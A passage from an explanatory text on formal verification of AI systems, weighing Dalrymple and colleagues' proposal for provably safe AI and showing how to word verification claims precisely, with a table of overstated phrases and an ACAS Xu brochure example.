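With ε = 0.001 and ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after 100 seconds, so guarantees over long periods need a model that is almost never wrong.

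Their second answer is that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs accurate predictions only along the path it takes, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant effect. The system's predictions may also be in a form that no person can inspect. The third answer is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it also applies to the five premises above.

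Nobody can predict precisely what people will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of possible actions. The proof must then hold for all of them. If the set is too wide, no design will pass. For example, a car that needs 10 metres to stop can't be proven safe if the model lets a pedestrian step out 3 metres ahead. If the set is too narrow, the proof doesn't cover some things that people really do.

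Scale is the most obvious obstacle, given how little anyone can prove about GPT-2. A partial solution is to verify what the AI system produces rather than the system itself. For instance, a language model might translate a program from C to Rust and supply a proof that the two programs behave the same way. A short, trusted checker can examine the proof even if nobody understands the language model. Dalrymple and colleagues also expected AI to write much of the proofs, and the large machine-checked proofs of 2026 support that prediction.

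This makes the proposal most promising where the output is a definite object with a precise requirement, such as a program or a DNA sequence. It helps less with open conversation or a household robot, because those lack a specification and a world model. Faster proof writing can help people explore candidate specifications, but people still have to decide which outcomes to accept.

### How to word a claim

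An accurate verification claim specifies the network, the property, the input set and the result. If it covers several instances, it also gives the number that the verifier left undecided.

| Phrase | What it leaves out | More accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The network is verified" | The property | "The verifier proved that, for these inputs, the output stays below this limit" |
| "Verified on 200 images" | The results | "The verifier proved robustness for 123 of 200 images and left 77 undecided" |
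| "Robust to attacks" | The kind and size of change | "No change of up to 1/255 per colour value alters the decision on these images" |
| "Certified", for an estimate from samples | The role of chance | "Holds with 95% confidence for inputs drawn in this way" |
| "Scales to 138 million parameters" | How many inputs vary | "Proved for a network with 138 million parameters when one pixel varies" |

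The word "safe" needs the most care, because it refers to the whole system. Suppose a supplier's brochure contains this sentence:

> Our collision-avoidance AI has been formally verified to be safe.

If the only evidence were the proof of ACAS Xu property 6, the supplier could write this instead:

α,β-CROWN proved that network 1_1, one of 45, always advises "clear of conflict" in the situations covered by property 6. Property 6 covers situations where the intruder is more than 12,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees to one side of the drone's nose, and flying within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite to the drone's heading. The proof assumes correct sensor readings and does not cover the other 44 networks or the drone's response to the advice.

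A brochure may not have room for that much detail. It could say "We proved one property of one of the system's 45 networks", which is short and still accurate, provided that readers can find the full statement elsewhere.
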